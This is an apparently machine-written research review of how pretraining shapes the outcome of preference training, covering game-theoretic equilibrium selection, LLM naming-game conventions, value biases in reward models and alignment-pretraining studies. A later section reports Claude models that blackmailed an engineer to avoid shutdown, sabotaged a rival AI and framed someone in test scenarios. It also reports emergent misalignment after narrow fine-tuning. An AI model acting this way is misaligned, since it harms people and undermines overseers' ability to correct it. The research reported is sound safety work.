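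If the players start on opposite sides of 3/4, the theorem guarantees convergence to some equilibrium when η is below 2, but doesn't identify which. For very small steps, the equilibrium is determined by ln(x³(1 − x)) − ln(y³(1 − y)), which stays constant throughout training. Here x and y are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose option 1. If player 2 starts at 0.9, play ends at the worse equilibrium whenever player 1 starts above about 0.54. A model with a strong habit of choosing the worse option can therefore pull its partner to that option, even if the partner starts well below 3/4.

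A shared starting point can prevent players from coordinating when they need to choose different options. Suppose each receives 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Two players with identical starting policies converge to choosing evenly at random, provided the step size is below 4, and each earns 1/2 on average. If the starting policies differ at all, the player more likely to choose option 1 ends up always choosing it, the other always chooses option 2, and each earns 1. Two exact copies of one model can't divide the roles this way unless some randomness in training makes their policies differ.

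### Several policies trained together

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extended the preference game to n policies. Policy i receives

Pr(its response beats the other n − 1 responses) − τ KL(π_i‖μ),

and all the policies share one reference model μ. The paper argues that because the players are symmetric, their policies must coincide at equilibrium. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this, as the game of choosing different options shows.

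Whether the extra players create extra equilibria depends on how the judge compares a group of responses. Wu and colleagues derive an update rule that averages a response's separate win rates against each opponent. The preference terms then cancel for every pair of players, so the earlier uniqueness proof still holds, and the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, in which every policy equals the two-player solution.

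A judge that looks at the whole group can behave differently. Imagine three policies that each answer a or b, and a judge that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. If two policies give the same answer and the third differs, each of the two wins half the time and the third never wins. If all three agree, each wins a third of the time. Always a and always b are then both strict equilibria. When each opponent answers a with probability x, answering a instead of b gains (2x − 1)/3, so the penalized equilibrium satisfies

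ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (2x − 1)/(3τ),

where p is the reference probability of a. At τ = 0.05, a reference of 0.6 leads to 99.9 percent a, and a reference of 0.4 leads to 99.9 percent b. The judge's payoffs are equal in both cases, but if only one answer is correct, the outcomes are not equally good.

Wu and colleagues also let each policy have its own judge, and acknowledge that their equilibrium guarantees don't cover this version. Here the payoffs can differ between equilibria. Suppose judge 1 prefers response U to V 90 percent of the time, V to W 60 percent, and W to U 60 percent, while judge 2 has exactly the opposite preferences. In one strict equilibrium, player 1 submits U and player 2 submits V, and each wins 90 percent of the time according to its own judge. In the other two, V against W and W against U, each player wins only 60 percent of the time. As the KL penalty shrinks,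 a uniform reference leads to the first equilibrium, while a reference that gives U a probability of 1 percent and splits the rest evenly between V and W leads to V against W.

This example needs judges with cyclic preferences. Wu and colleagues used three reward models as judges, which each score every response. If preferences follow scores, the highest-scoring response is a player's best choice against any opponent, so the game without the penalty has one equilibrium, barring ties. Multiplayer training can have isolated equilibria in principle, but there is no evidence of them in these experiments.

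### Players who dislike risk

In the standard game, a response that beats every opponent half the time is worth the same as one that beats half of them nearly always and the rest almost never. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average win rate with a risk-adjusted value that can penalize such variation. One common choice is the entropic measure,

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θ × win probability)],

where the expectation is over the opponent's responses and a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk.

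The paper states that the resulting game has a unique equilibrium at every positive penalty, but its convergence proof requires the penalty to be large relative to the distortion from the risk adjustment. A small example shows that uniqueness can fail without that condition.

In an example with four responses, J ties with K and M ties with N, while J beats M, M beats K, K beats N and N beats J, each 90 percent of the time. Against an opponent who mixes J and K evenly, submitting J gives a certain win probability of 0.5. Submitting M gives 0.1 against J and 0.9 against K, which also averages 0.5 but has a risk-adjusted value of only 0.235 when θ = 5. The even mixture of J and K is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the even mixture of M and N. For risk-neutral players, any blend of those two mixtures is also an equilibrium, but risk-averse players prefer whichever pair the opponent uses more.

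With a uniform reference and θ = 5, the penalized game has several equilibria when τ is below about 0.116. At τ = 0.05, one puts about 99.5 percent of its probability on J and K, another puts as much on M and N, and a third is uniform. The uniform equilibrium has a risk-adjusted value of about 0.33, compared with nearly 0.5 for the other two. If the reference gives the two members of each pair equal probability, training selects the equilibrium on the pair with the larger total reference probability as the penalty shrinks. Risk aversion can turn a connected set of equilibria into separate ones, even with two players and a single judge.

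### A model that judges itself

When a model judges its own outputs, training changes the payoffs as well as the policy. Let P(π) be the model's preference matrix when its policy is π. A policy is self-consistent if no response beats it on average according to its own judgments, meaning that every entry of P(π)π is zero or negative. If the judge were fixed, this would be the ordinary equilibrium condition.

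Suppose there are two answers, a and b, and an independent judge would prefer b 55 percent of the time. The model's own judgment depends partly on familiarity. If it gives a with probability x, it prefers a with probability 0.25 + 0.4x. A model that always answers a prefers a 65 percent of the time, and one that always answers b prefers b 75 percent of the time, so both policies are self-consistent. The boundary between them is x = 0.625.

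With a KL penalty, the final policy satisfies

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (0.4x − 0.25)/τ.

From a reference probability of p = 0.7 and with τ = 0.02, three choices of judge give very different results:

| Judge | Final probability of a |
|---|---|
| Independent judge | 16% |
| The reference model, frozen as the judge | 91% |
| The current policy | more than 99.9% |

Freezing the judge stops the initial bias from growing but doesn't remove it. A strong penalty also helps, since there is only one solution when τ is at least 0.1. If quality matters more than familiarity, so that the independent edge of 0.05 is more than half the familiarity coefficient, always choosing b is the only self-consistent policy. The example shows that several outcomes are possible, but whether a real model has them depends on how strongly its judgments follow what it already tends to produce.

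Performative prediction is a related problem in which deploying a model changes the data that later models learn from. Wang, Acharya and colleagues applied their theorem to two banks whose lending rules affect which customers each bank sees. The banks may adopt the same rule or different ones, depending on the payoffs and the starting policies.

### Human conventions in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy provides evidence on a much larger scale. Seven players move simultaneously and compete for 34 supply centres. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves. There may be many possible conventions for cooperation, but people use only a few.

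*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) describes an earlier agent, DORA, that learned by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version of the game. In the seven-player version, it did well with copies of itself but poorly with other agents. We would expect this if self-play finds a workable convention that other players don't share.

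*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gave each player the game's payoff minus λ times the KL divergence from a policy trained to imitate people. This is the usual KL penalty, with human play as the reference. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6 percent better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, it averaged 32.9 percent of the points, compared with 31.3 percent for the best unpenalized agent and 7.9 percent for imitation alone.

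Bakhtin and colleagues then also used the penalty during self-play training. They tested two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in 200 games with 62 human participants, with one agent playing against six people in each game. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Bakhtin and colleagues report that self-play initialized with an imitation policy performed better with human-like agents than self-play from scratch, but still drifted away from equilibria compatible with human play. A continuing penalty for diverging from the imitation policy kept the agent closer to human play. In a game with many conventions, the starting model and the reference model can therefore have different effects even when they are the same policy.

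These results don't show which equilibrium any agent reached, and Jacob and colleagues prove approximate convergence to a Nash equilibrium only for two-player zero-sum games. Better scores could also come from predicting opponents more accurately. Diplodocus plans as if all players stay fairly close to human play, but then chooses its own moves with a weaker penalty for departing from it. The human policy is therefore partly a belief about how others will play, like the prior in Harsanyi's tracing procedure.

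### Conventions among language models

In a naming game, players earn points for choosing the same name as their partner. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) notes that this game has one consensus equilibrium for each available name. The payoffs don't favour any of these equilibria.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed an agent's last five interactions but didn't mention a wider population. The researchers didn't train the models, so only these memories changed. They ran 20 to 40 games with each of four models, and every model's populations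 reached a shared convention. For all but the oldest model, Llama 2, this took about 15 rounds.

Some letters won more runs than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on A, which individual agents also overwhelmingly preferred. But a collective bias could emerge even when agents had no detectable initial preference. Given only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 first chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, they chose M 56.3 percent of the time, and M became the stronger convention.

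The bias came from how the model responded to its memories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. So a model's first-response probabilities don't capture everything about it that influences the outcome. Ashery and colleagues report that the results also held for models without fine-tuning, so post-training isn't necessary for such biases.

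The weaker conventions were easier to overturn. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other name and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. Depending on the model and the convention, these agents had to make up 2 to 67 percent of the population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any such agents, although no agent could gain points by switching alone, so a model's habits can move a population out of an equilibrium as well as influence which one it reaches.

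### Shared prior or chance

If copies of a model reach the same convention in every run, their shared tendencies are selecting it. Chance also affects the outcome if the convention varies between runs while the model and rules stay the same. The original populations of 24 showed the effects of both shared tendencies and chance, since some conventions were clear favourites but the winner still varied. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) points out that populations can reach consensus even when no agent initially favours any label, so consensus by itself isn't evidence of a shared preference.

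Population size helps separate the two, because a small bias that is hard to tell from luck in a small group produces nearly the same outcome every time in a large one. Suppose half the agents use each of two names, and each step switches one agent to name Q with probability 0.51 or away from it with probability 0.49. This is a biased random walk, and the probability that everyone ends up using Q is 1/(1 + (0.49/0.51)^(N/2)), where N is the number of agents. That probability is 62 percent with 24 agents, 98 percent with 200, and nearly 100 percent with 1,000.

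Language models show a similar pattern. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues that tested four models on eleven pairs of competing words. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where agents had been neutral. Above a certain population size, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words.

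To study populations this large, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces live models with tables of the probability that a model chooses each word after each possible memory. These tables closely reproduced the behaviour of live models. Researchers can also use them to rerun a population with the same tendencies but different random draws, which separates the effect of the shared model from the effect of chance.

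## What post-training keeps from pretraining

If the pretrained prior helps determine the outcome of preference training, models that differ only in pretraining should still differ after identical post-training. Testing this directly requires pretraining several models from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put the cost at about $35,000 per model, even for models with only 6.9 billion parameters. Other researchers have compared models from different developers or followed a single model through the stages of post-training.

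### Identical post-training after different pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining a language model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave badly. They compared four models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, a stage called midtraining. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed about 9 percent of the documents, including most text about AI. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of their tokens. In these documents, AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers, or the aligned alternative.

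All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. This post-training closely followed the recipe for Olmo 3 but left out its final stage of reinforcement learning.

The main test had 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. When the prompt told the models that they were AI systems, they chose the misaligned action this often:

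| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned examples | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned examples | 9.2% | 12.4% |

Most of the benefit of the aligned examples remained after post-training. Before post-training, the model that saw them had a rate of misaligned choices 35.5 points lower than the model with ordinary text, and afterwards its rate was 28.6 points lower. But the model with misaligned examples went from the highest rate to the second lowest. The same post-training nearly halved its rate and hardly changed that of the model with ordinary text. A pretrained model's rate is therefore a poor guide to its rate after post-training, even when the post-training is identical.

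The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook for which the researchers wrote no synthetic documents. The final rates on these questions were 39, 26, 19 and 10 percent, in the same order, so the differences extended beyond scenarios the documents described.

Post-training preserved one difference between the models but removed most of their differences on personality tests. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned examples had scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the model trained on ordinary text.

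Tice and colleagues report results only from before and after fine-tuning and DPO together, so the separate effect of each stage is unknown. They also trained only one model per condition, so they couldn't measure how much two identical pretraining runs would differ by chance. Their safety data mostly covered dangerous or toxic requests from users, while the test questions were about the AI's own conduct. More relevant post-training might have left less of the original difference. The public Olmo 3 model of similar size, which had much longer pretraining and fuller post-training but none of these synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action 13.6 percent of the time.

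### Early and late exposure

The synthetic documents had a different effect when they were added late. Tice and colleagues started with the model trained on ordinary text and added the documents either only during midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. Both versions were trained on about 0.5 billion synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the models trained on the documents throughout.

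| Synthetic documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned, at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Aligned, at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The two models that saw documents at the very end were the same model until the last billion tokens. After half a billion tokens of opposite examples, one had a rate of 0.9 percent and the other 73.5 percent. After identical post-training, they were still 33 percentage points apart, a little less than half the original difference.

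Before post-training, both aligned and misaligned documents had more effect when they came late in pretraining than when they were spread throughout it. But after post-training, aligned documents worked best if they had been spread throughout. By then, only late misaligned documents left the model worse than the one trained on ordinary text.

Timing also matters for specialist knowledge. Developers can repeat 300 million tokens of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs during a one-billion-parameter model's pretraining, then fine-tune it on the same material. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this lowers the model's loss on new examples from that field by 0.8 to 2 percent, and the model forgets less of its general knowledge. Smaller specialist datasets work better when introduced later in pretraining. These results concern knowledge and don't show that a model's values behave the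 same way.

### Inherited values in the judge

A reward model usually starts out as a language model too, so pretraining can influence it as well as the policy. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

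The Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

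Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. They also compared the models by treating one as the result of training the other. In the formula for reward-based training, the reward equals β times the log of the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, up to a constant. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward that would turn the first into the second.

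Very rare tokens can have extreme ratios that make no practical difference, so Christian and colleagues weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. In a comparison of two small models across about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the difference generally grew with model size.

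To see whether preference data would remove these leanings, the researchers trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. More data helped, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took about 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and 100,000 pairs didn't close their gap with either of the others.

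Another group trained two reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a large gap also remained between them. The group's method is designed to preserve some of the language model's original abilities, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues report that Murthy and colleagues, who tracked how language models trade off values during reinforcement learning, also found gaps that were widest at the start and narrowed but did not close.

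Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as data, so we can't tell from these comparisons what in pretraining caused the difference. The controlled runs also started from instruction-tuned models, so the evidence that the leanings come from pretraining is that the purely pretrained versions already have them.

In preference training, a smaller penalty (β) for departing from the reference model weakens that model's influence but magnifies any leaning in the judge, as it does estimation errors. With Munos and colleagues' β of 0.05, a difference of 0.1 in the judge's rewards, inherited from pretraining, multiplies the odds between two answers by about 7.4. Resetting or dropping the reference model wouldn't remove the effect of that leaning.

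### Whether fine-tuning or preference training moves values more

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that models took on contested topics through both main stages of post-training. They began with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed, and agreed with two of the researchers on 92 percent of a sample.

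Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, 72 percent of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers, 67 percent were supportive. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, with most of the change in the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Two copies of one pretrained model can therefore start preference training with different reference models.

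Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, using PPO, DPO and SimPO separately. PPO and DPO use the fine-tuned model as a reference, while SimPO has no reference model and trains the model to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin. On one of the datasets, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, so the paper's conclusion that preference training caused little or no drift is too strong for some topics. On abortion, the three methods raised support by only 5 to 11 points.

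The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style or length. To give the methods a clearer signal, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained the same fine-tuned model twice, once with the supporting answers marked as preferred and once with the labels reversed.

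PPO barely changed the model's stance on immigration in either case, with support shifting by 0 and −2 points. A smaller KL penalty allowed larger changes. DPO greatly strengthened support when the labels favoured it, but reversing the labels moved the model only partway towards opposition, which didn't become its main stance. The reported values for the two DPO runs, 0.53 and 0.46, are hard to compare because the paper labels both as support, even though the second run rewarded opposition.

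SimPO raised support by 15 points when the labels favoured it, more slowly than DPO. The lack of a reference model therefore didn't make it depart further from the fine-tuned stance. Varying the margin made little difference. For DPO, Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β holds the model closer to the reference, but a smaller β usually lets the model move further away, so their explanation of that result needs caution.

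There is some evidence from larger models that supervised fine-tuning matters more than the training stages after it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which went through every training stage, with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. For each model, the two versions scored very similarly on ethical dilemmas, on refusals of harmless and harmful requests, and on a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts. Google DeepMind warns against extending the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

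This comparison attributes most of the safety-related behaviour to pretraining and fine-tuning together, but it can't separate the two. The obvious next step is to remove examples of unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data, but Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. It studies three traits that fine-tuned Gemini models have and other models don't, including negative emotion and confusion about dates. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a trait that persists after developers remove its visible examples.

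### Whether aligned models spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term elasticity for models' tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour, and divides it into two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns to that distribution when further training works against the alignment.

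Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model compresses a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together, and a little unrelated data is added. They derived that compression of each original dataset then worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. They compared this to two springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force. If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger than the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times faster than its fit to the pretraining data.

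Training an aligned model back towards its earlier behaviour produced a lower training loss than training it forwards had, for every model and dataset tested. The tendency to revert grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it. They continued training their post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models had seen 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during fine-tuning, a ratio of nearly 140 to 1, so the theory predicts that they would lose what they learned in fine-tuning much faster. But the rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their levels at the end of post-training instead of returning to those of the pretrained models.

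The theory also treats all the data as a single collection, so the order of training plays no role in it. But order mattered a great deal in the models with synthetic documents. Before post-training, half a billion tokens at the very end had a larger effect than eleven times as many spread throughout, which dataset size alone can't explain.

These results don't rule out reversion in general. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity theory to individual training examples and argues that some cause much more reversion than others. The examples that cause the most are those whose target answers differ sharply from the aligned model's predictions. Programming exercises and multiple-choice questions may contain few such examples, so a different set of harmless data could have caused more reversion.

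### When later training overrides the starting point

Some later training changes a model's behaviour regardless of what its pretraining contained. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns to give one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues tested whether aligned examples in pretraining would protect against this. They fine-tuned each of their four main post-trained models on datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports recommendations. In each dataset, users asked innocent questions and received subtly harmful answers.

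All four models became broadly misaligned after each kind of training, and none of the pretraining conditions gave consistent protection. The model pretrained with aligned examples had been the best behaved, but after further training on only risky financial advice, it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Its advantage had survived fine-tuning on millions of ordinary conversations and a long run of harmless training, but it did not survive a small adjustment on harmful answers.

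Later training can also improve behaviour that earlier stages left poor. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the model acted on its own through software tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competing AI's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average. The researchers fine-tuned it on several alternative datasets:

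| Additional fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, in a larger amount | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of the right action helped only slightly, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The advice dataset was the least similar to the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, but it achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. A Claude model rewrote each answer in the final data to fit the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should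 behave. Without that step, the rate rose to 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters before fine-tuning it. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The documents resembled pretraining text, so the method is closer to the late exposure in *Alignment Pretraining* than to ordinary post-training. The result shows that a model's early tendencies can change after its original pretraining, with a small fraction of the compute needed to start again.

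The two studies got different results from training on fiction. Kutasov and colleagues got a clear improvement from just 14 million tokens of stories. Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of fiction with kind and reliable AI characters to midtraining, and it worked far less well than documents written for their test scenarios. Their models were much smaller than Claude, and their stories gave more space to plot and other characters, so the kind of model and the kind of story may both matter.

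The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues started from four versions of a smaller Claude model, one with ordinary fine-tuning and three that had also been trained on the constitution documents. Behaviour improved further in all four, and the versions trained on the documents kept their lead.

AI systems can now find such interventions themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed post-training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The agents developed their methods in training runs of about half an hour on a single processor. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on models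 up to 4.7 times larger.

### How widely the changes apply

A better score on one test doesn't show that a disposition has changed everywhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on scenarios like those in their test, its score improved, but its results on separate automated audits of its behaviour didn't. A model trained instead on advice to users did best on an audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour.

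Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, but it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. After training on the constitution documents, models gave different answers about Claude's beliefs than about their own, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

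By December 2026, these difficulties had helped shape the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

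## Whether equilibrium selection explains the inherited dispositions

Tice and colleagues' model with ordinary pretraining chose misaligned actions more than three times as often as the model whose pretraining included aligned examples, even though both had the same post-training. Equilibrium selection is one possible explanation. If the judge has no preference between two dispositions, every mixture of them can be an equilibrium, and a KL penalty selects the mixture nearest the reference model. The trained model would then keep the reference model's odds between the two dispositions.

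This explanation assumes that preference training behaves like a game, that the judge is nearly indifferent about the disposition, and that training gets close to an equilibrium. It also assumes that the reference model produces the alternatives often enough for training to find them, and that a network's shared parameters don't distort the choice of equilibrium.

### Whether preference training behaves like a game

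Most developers don't train their models against an opponent, but the argument can still hold. It requires only that the trained policy equal the reference model reweighted by the judge's preferences. The exact solution of reward-based training has this form, and tied responses keep the odds relative to each other that they had in the reference model.

DPO on a fixed set of pairs doesn't guarantee even that. Its loss depends only on the odds between the two responses in each pair. If the data compare a with b but never compare either with a third response c, any policy with the right odds of a to b minimizes the loss, however much probability it gives to c. The reweighted reference is one of infinitely many minimizers. Tice and colleagues used DPO on pairs that other models had written, so the projection theorem doesn't determine which policy their training should reach.

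### Whether the judge is indifferent

The best support comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets express nearly identical values. If both responses in a pair take the same stance, the pair gives no information about which stance raters prefer. A reward model trained on such pairs still scores each stance, and the scores may differ.

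Christian and colleagues found that reward models had inherited leanings of this kind from their base models. They also cite their earlier analysis of ten reward models, in which the choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variance in how differently the models ranked words and other tokens.

Training preserves the prior odds only if the judge is very close to indifferent. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, a judge who prefers one disposition 50.8 percent of the time multiplies that disposition's odds by 2.7. At 52 percent, the factor is 12. No published preference dataset in these studies measures a disposition that precisely.

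### Whether training gets close to an equilibrium

Whether training converges may not matter for exact ties. If the judge treats two responses alike in every comparison, multiplicative updates keep the odds between them constant, so stopping early doesn't change those odds. Convergence matters when two responses tie with each other but differ in how often they beat a third, as A and B did against D.

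It is also hard to check, because the duality gap depends on the best possible opponent. An experimenter can only train an opponent and see how often it wins, which gives a lower bound on the gap.

Ordinary policy gradients, which adjust the logits directly, don't preserve ties even in a simple table of probabilities. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed training that maximizes expected reward with very small steps. If p(i) is the probability of outcome i and A(i) is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, then

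d/dt ln(p(i)/p(j)) = p(i)A(i) − p(j)A(j).

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but the more probable one gains faster. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.5. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, and the wrong one earns 0. If z and z′ are the logits of the two correct answers, e^(−z) − e^(−z′) stays constant during training. When the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1 percent, the more probable correct answer is 4.8 times as likely as the other, up from 1.5 times. At 0.1 percent, it is about 12.8 times as likely. Under multiplicative weights, the ratio would stay at 1.5.

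Exact ties diverge much more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe. The advantage shrinks as wrong answers disappear, and in the long run the odds in this example grow roughly with the square root of training time.

Collapse also occurred in an experiment on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sample relative to others in its group, concentrated on one region despite an exploration bonus. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group restored all four. In theory, that correction makes final probabilities proportional to rewards, so two equally rewarded dispositions would end up equally likely regardless of the prior.

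A KL penalty can prevent collapse, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable even with one. In a simplified model of training with noisy rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that any positive KL weight gives a single stable mixture of good and bad answers, though this mixture can still approach all good or all bad as the weight approaches zero. When answers have exactly equal rewards, the optimal mixture under the ordinary KL penalty keeps their odds from the reference model. A penalty can therefore preserve an inherited disposition that policy gradients would amplify without it.

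### Whether training can reach the alternatives

If the model never produces an alternative during training, the judge can't reward it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. For a target policy ρ and a model μ, it is

Cov_N = Pr(ρ(y)/μ(y) ≥ N),

where the response y comes from the target. A low value is good, because it means that the model rarely gives the target's responses less than 1/N of their target probability.

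Suppose the target always shows the alternative disposition, while the model shows it in 5 percent of responses to 90 percent of the prompts and in 1 of every 100,000 responses to the rest. The coverage profile at N = 64 is then 0.1. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They describe the corresponding requirement for reinforcement learning as "less well understood".

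Pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, a model's KL divergence from the data kept falling while its coverage sometimes got worse. Two pretrained models with the same loss could therefore differ in which alternatives later training can find.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested what happens when a model almost never samples a successful response. The problems used two operations on a five-digit string: rotating it one place to the left, and adding three to its first digit, modulo ten. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu trained three small models on different combinations of single operations and full sequences, then trained every version with 150 GRPO updates. Each version answered 150 new problems, 64 times per problem, both before and after GRPO.

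| Model and earlier training | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations separately | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, both operations separately | 0% | 0% |
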